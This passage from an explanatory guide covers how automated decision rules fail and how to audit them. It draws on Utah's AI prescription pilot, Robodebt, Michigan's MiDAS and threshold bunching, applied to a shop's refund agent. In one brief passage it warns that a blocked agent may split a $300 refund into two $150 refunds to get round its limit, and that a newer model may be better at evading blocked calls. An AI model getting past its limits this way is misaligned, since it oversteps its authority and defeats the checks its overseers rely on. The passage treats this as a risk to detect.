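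The proposal also names some drugs but omits similar ones. Ticagrelor is on the list and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, but the office did not include it in the bleeding questions. Hydrochlorothiazide is a diuretic similar to chlorthalidone and can disturb the same salts, but it has no blood test requirement. Naming a category instead can cover too many drugs. The office suggested removing antiarrhythmic drugs "more broadly" along with flecainide, but under a standard classification these include metoprolol and other common blood pressure drugs, which the office probably did not intend to remove.

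For the clot-preventing drugs, the new safeguards also conflict with Option B. Under Option B, a patient could decline both the record search and the appointment, but would then have to supply current laboratory values some other way, because Doctronic could not release the drug without them. In effect, the office had proposed something close to Option A for these drugs while recommending Option B for the pilot as a whole.

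### Where the pilot stands

The two contract changes listed in the office's FAQ are the new threshold of 250 prescriptions per group and the removal of flecainide and butalbital. Butalbital is a barbiturate in some headache tablets and can be addictive. Federal rules have long exempted certain products that combine it with other drugs from the controls on pure butalbital, which may explain how it got onto a list meant to exclude controlled substances. The office does not say why it removed butalbital.

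The state's slides for the medical board also mention better access to health records, clearer terms on liability and a "clarification of process on certain drugs". They do not specify whether Doctronic must follow the proposed bleeding questions, blood tests and visit schedules exactly as the office wrote them in May.

Utah has since approved more medical pilots. When it announced three in October, the office's director, Zach Boyd, described one of them, Nolla's acne treatment, as "comparatively low risk", according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The limits were firmer this time. Nolla's AI may treat only adults, may prescribe only medicines applied to the skin, and must stop if the acne exceeds a set severity score or the patient is pregnant. Two physicians review every prescription in the first phase.

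Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but in April physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The office had said that continuing the agreement would require a new decision. As of early December, it is not publicly clear whether the office granted an extension or whether any group of drugs has reached the second phase. If it did not grant an extension, the relief from state rules has lapsed and a licensed clinician must again authorise each renewal.

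## How precise conditions fail in use, and how to revise them

The refund agent's conditions are now exact, and software enforces them, but they can still be wrong. Each one stands in for something the shop cares about, such as whether the customer sent the goods back. A condition may be a poor substitute from the start, or become one after launch even if nobody changes the policy.

### An exact measure of the wrong thing

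From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, as the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains, but employers gave the tax office only a total for a year or a period of work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes what the software did with that total:

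1. It compared the employer's total with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency.
2. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.
4. If the average was more than the person could earn in a fortnight on full benefits, it raised a debt.

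Suppose a cook earns A$26,000 in six months, then claims benefits for the year's other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income for them. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all, even though she owes nothing.

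The averaged figure would pass the shop's tests for an observable condition, even though it did not measure fortnightly income. The total was available, it came from employers, not the software, and anyone who divided it by 26 would get the same answer. But the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

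The scheme also treated a missing answer as evidence against the person. The shop's software instead sends the refund to staff when a value is missing.

There were early signs of trouble. According to the Royal Commission, a pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals also struck down averaging in numerous cases. But managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a wrong debt improved both figures. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

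Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, its computer system for unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed every case in which the person had not appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

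| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer system, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. An overpayment is easy to calculate, but it does not show intent. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later learned that the person had not earned them during the weeks of the claim, which is close to the Australian error. The higher error rate of 93% that is often quoted comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

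Checking the underlying fact instead of the substitute reveals both errors. For the shop, that means opening a sample of returned boxes, because rereading the warehouse log would only confirm that the boxes were marked "received".

### Cases that people shape to fit

Once people know a limit, some of them will arrange their cases to fall below it. A histogram, which counts cases in bands of equal width, can reveal this. Suppose the shop counts a month's refund requests in bands of $10, with one mark for about five requests:

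```
$120.01–$130   ###########                  56
$130.01–$140   ##########                   52
$140.01–$150   ##########                   49
$150.01–$160   ##########################  131
$160.01–$170   ####                         19
$170.01–$180   ########                     38
$180.01–$190   ########                     40
```

The number of requests declines gently across the other bands, which suggests there should be about 46 in the band just below the $160 limit and 44 in the band just above it. The lower band has about 85 more than expected, and the upper band has about 25 fewer. Economists call such a spike bunching. A popular coffee machine that costs $159 would produce a similar spike, so the shop should check which products are in the lower band. It could also move the limit to $150 for a while and see whether the spike moves too.

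Government buyers in Colombia may use faster, less competitive procedures for purchases up to certain limits, which depend on the buyer's budget and rise with the minimum wage every January. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, compared the estimated values of purchases with each buyer's limit. In the last 5% below the limit for small purchases, they found about 57,700 purchases where a smooth curve would predict about 8,100. This spike moved with the limit each year, while the smaller spikes at round numbers stayed where they were.

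Splitting large purchases into several smaller ones seems to account for little of the spike. Purchases just below the limit were no more likely than other small purchases to have a related one by the same buyer within 45 days. Most of the excess below the limit didn't come from trimming slightly larger purchases either, because the shortfall between the limit and one and a half times the limit was only 31% as large. Buyers may have moved some purchases from other procedures because the small-purchase route was easier. A histogram can therefore show that people respond to a limit, but not how.

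The cases in a spike can also differ from their neighbours. In Colombia, buyers normally have to hold an open tender for contracts above the higher limit. Contracts bunched just below it attracted about 3.5 bidders each, compared with 7.0 for those just above. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts manipulated around new limits in the Czech Republic were three times as likely to go to firms that can hide their owners. An auditor should therefore check more cases near a limit than elsewhere.

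Splitting is a more familiar problem in money-laundering control. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. In 1987 the Treasury began requiring them to add up each person's transactions over the day because people were dividing large sums to avoid a report, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Somebody can still deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, so banks must also report activity that looks like deliberate splitting. Lowering the limit does not remove the incentive to split. In some areas near the Mexican border, money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, and the authorities encourage them to report customers who seem to be staying below that figure too, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for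 Money Services Businesses* (2026).

An agent can split a payment without any dishonest purpose. If software blocks a $300 refund, an agent trying to finish the task may propose two refunds of $150. The shop's limit on total refunds to one account would stop the second, but it would not stop a customer who uses two accounts. The shop should search its log for blocked calls soon followed by smaller ones for the same order, and for several accounts whose refunds go to one card.

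### Fields that an interested party fills in

Colombian buyers can easily stay below a limit, partly because they write the estimated value themselves. The law then allows a contract to grow by up to half after the award, so a limit on the first estimate does not limit what the government finally pays. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that 46.2% of the contracts bunched below the tender limit ended up above it. Additions were almost as common among contracts awarded just above the limit (44%) as among the bunched ones (49%), so not all of this growth was planned.

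Comparing the field with a later value that somebody else records can reveal this. In Colombia, that value is the final price. In the shop, "seal unbroken" is a likely weak point. Warehouse staff gain nothing directly from a refund, but if their manager counts parcels per hour, they have a reason to mark seals as unbroken without looking. Suppose they recorded 80% of seals as unbroken before the agent's launch and 97% a month later. Customers probably did not become that much more careful in a month, so a supervisor should inspect some of the boxes.

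The shop may not be able to find a source with no stake in the outcome, but it can avoid relying on one person's entry. For example, it can compare the parcel's weight on the carrier's scales with the product's weight in the catalogue. A fraudster could still use bricks to match the weight, but that takes more effort.

### A fixed limit while the world changes

The American reporting limit of $10,000 dates from 1972, and nobody has adjusted it for inflation. The GAO calculates that an equivalent limit in 2023 would have been about $72,880. As prices rose, more ordinary transactions crossed the limit, and the number of reports has grown by about 62% since 2002. Law enforcement agencies used the main search system to open only about 5% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Most of the rest look like needless escalations, although the reporting rule may deter some criminals.

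A Senate bill would raise the $10,000 limit to $30,000 and adjust it every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In September 2026, the Treasury secretary told Congress that the administration was moving towards looser reporting rules (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*), but the $10,000 limit was still in force that month.

The refund agent's $160 limit depends on the cost of a review and on error rates as well as on prices, so adjusting it automatically for inflation would not be enough. If a review cost $7.50 instead of $6, the same calculation would give a limit of about $205. If dishonest customers learned to exploit the agent and the upper bound on its error rate rose from 4.16% to 6%, the limit would fall to about $110. The shop should therefore store the calculation with the limit and repeat it whenever an input changes.

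A change in the share of requests that meet the conditions is a useful warning. If the rules stayed the same but the agent handled 65% of requests in January and 50% in June, then prices, products or customers have changed, or one of the data sources has a fault. The counts for each line of the policy will show which conditions account for the drop.

### Authority that grows without a fresh decision

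Before Robodebt, Australian officials used income averaging in limited circumstances, often with the agreement of the person concerned. Under the scheme, averaging became automatic whenever the person failed to supply other information that the agency accepted. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". Ministers therefore approved the scheme without being told about its most important change, the automatic use of averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later concluded that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared.

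An agent's authority can also grow without deception. Holmström argues that screen design often shifts authority to the agent. An agent that drafts replies in the same window from which staff send them is close to sending them itself, especially if staff have speed targets. Holmström also expects people's threshold for stepping in to rise as they get used to the system. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but a shop can easily check whether it applies.

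Small increases add up as well. If a manager raises the refund limit by 10% every two months because "nothing went wrong", $160 becomes about $283 after a year. No single step looks large, as in the sorites paradox. The list of eligible products can grow in the same way. The shop should compare every proposed change with the limits in force at the last full audit, rather than the current ones.

### Why an audit of escalated cases misleads

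Staff already read the cases that the agent escalates, so it is tempting to judge the conditions from those. But every wrongly admitted case is, by definition, among the cases that the agent handled alone. Suppose the shop receives 3,000 requests a month, and finds that 400 of the 1,000 escalated ones did not need a person. It loosens a condition, and the next month looks like this:

| | Before | After loosening |
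|---|---|---|
| Agent handles alone | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Wrongly admitted | 60 | 100 |
| Staff receive | 1,000 | 600 |
| Needlessly escalated | 400 | 40 |
| Needless share of the staff's queue | 40% | 7% |

Since the change, the number of wrongly admitted cases has risen by two-thirds. Someone who reads only the queue cannot see this increase and would judge the change a clear success, because the needless share has fallen from 40% to 7% and staff have 400 fewer cases to read.

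Complaints and appeals leave many wrong decisions undiscovered. A customer who has wrongly received money will not complain, and many people harmed by a wrong decision do not challenge it. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955, or about 7%, of the 67,739 fraud findings from the period under review. The state later reversed roughly 44,000 of the other 62,784.

An organisation that watches for only one kind of error may also start making the opposite kind. Michigan's unemployment agency had wrongly accused thousands of claimants. During the pandemic, its managers removed fraud controls from MiDAS to process claims faster, according to an audit reported by Bridge Michigan, and the agency paid many people who did not qualify. WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) gives the state Auditor General's estimate that the agency overpaid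 pandemic-related claims by $3.9 billion.

### Auditing a random sample of both

Each month the shop can audit its conditions like this:

1. Software picks 200 refunds at random from those the agent paid alone, and 100 from those it escalated.
2. It mixes the files and removes any sign of who made the decision.
3. An auditor decides for each file whether a person needed to see the case, and checks at least some facts outside the records that the conditions use, for instance by opening the box.
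4. The shop calculates the share of wrongly admitted cases in the first group and of needlessly escalated cases in the second.

The mixing matters because a reviewer who knows the system's answer may lean towards it. Michigan reversed 44% of the findings that both the computer system and an investigator had handled. Those investigators may have received harder cases, but many seem to have confirmed the system's conclusion.

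If 60 of 2,000 cases were wrongly admitted, a sample of 200 should contain about six of them. With exactly six, the estimated rate is 3% and the 95% upper bound is about 5.8%. The sample should also include refunds that staff cancelled during the 24-hour hold, because the conditions let them through even though the shop lost no money. The World Economic Forum likewise recommends recording near-misses so that organisations can strengthen their controls before a failure causes harm.

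Because people may shape cases to fit, the auditor should look more closely near the limit. Suppose 200 of the agent's 2,000 refunds were between $140 and $160. The auditor reads 100 of those and finds eight errors, then reads 100 of the other 1,800 and finds two. Adding these together gives 10 errors in 200 files, or 5%, but that overstates the rate because the sample contains too many refunds from near the limit. The shop has to scale each group back to its real size:

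(0.08 × 200) + (0.02 × 1,800) = 16 + 36 = 52 errors, or 2.6% of 2,000

The overall error rate is acceptable, but the 8% rate near the $160 limit is too high, because the break-even rule supports a limit of only $80 at that rate. The shop should lower the limit to $140 until it knows why refunds just below $160 go wrong so often.

### Deciding in advance what changes a limit

Before it sees the results, the shop should write down what would lead it to change a limit. It should ask for stronger evidence to widen a limit than to narrow one, because wrongly paid refunds are harder to notice than needless escalations.

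Suppose a manager wants to raise the limit from $160 to $200. The break-even rule allows this if the agent's error rate is below 0.5% + ($6 ÷ $200), or 3.5%. Staff currently handle refunds between $160 and $200, so the shop can have the agent record what it would decide, without paying any refunds, and compare its decisions with an auditor's. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3.5%, the agent may make at most three errors in 250 such refunds. The shop should fix both numbers in advance and not repeat the audit until the agent passes, since each attempt gives a poor agent another chance to pass by luck.

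For narrowing, a plain estimate is enough. A $160 limit stops paying for itself at an error rate of 4.25%, so the shop could act if a monthly sample of 200 contains nine errors or more. An agent whose true error rate is 2% would set off this alarm by chance in about 2% of months. Some events should lead to a response before any audit:

| Event | Response at once | Condition for returning to normal |
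|---|---|---|
| Nine or more errors in a random sample of 200 | Halve the amount limit | The shop finds the cause and a new audit passes |
| One refund message reveals a customer's address to a stranger | Suspend the agent | The owner approves a correction |
| A spike appears just below a limit | Audit every refund in that band | The shop can explain the spike |
| The warehouse changes its software | Escalate all refunds that rely on its log | The tests on each side of every limit pass |
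| The returns policy or the law changes | Escalate the affected refunds | The owner approves new conditions |
| A new version of either model arrives | Keep the new version from paying or checking refunds | It passes its own tests and audit |

Permission can be withdrawn automatically, as in the EU, where a payment provider loses its exemption if fraud stays too high. It can also be withdrawn after experts criticize it, even if no harm has been recorded, as when Utah removed flecainide from the list of drugs its AI may renew. For an agent that handles refunds, any supervisor on duty should be able to narrow or suspend its permission, but only the person responsible for refunds should be able to widen or restore it.

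A new model version belongs on the list even if the supplier describes it as an improvement. The $160 limit rests on an audit of the old version. The new one may misread different messages, or be better at finding a way around a blocked call. Holmström includes model updates among the events that require a new approval, together with changes to the prompt and shifts in how often staff override the agent. The World Economic Forum says a person should review such updates before they take effect. In practice the shop can:

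1. keep the old version running, or send refunds to staff if the supplier has withdrawn it;
2. run the new version on past requests whose correct outcome an auditor has already established;
3. let it propose refunds on live requests without paying them;
4. start paying under a lower limit, and return to $160 only after a fresh audit.

The shop also has to know when there is a new version. Suppliers sometimes change the model without changing the product name, so the contract should require notice, and the log should record the version used for each refund.

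Finally, the permission should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after a year, unless its owner renews it. Protections should not expire automatically. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency remove a marker for a vulnerable person only when there is evidence that the person is no longer vulnerable, rather than let it lapse. Likewise, an open fraud review or product recall should stay on the shop's exclusion list until somebody closes it.
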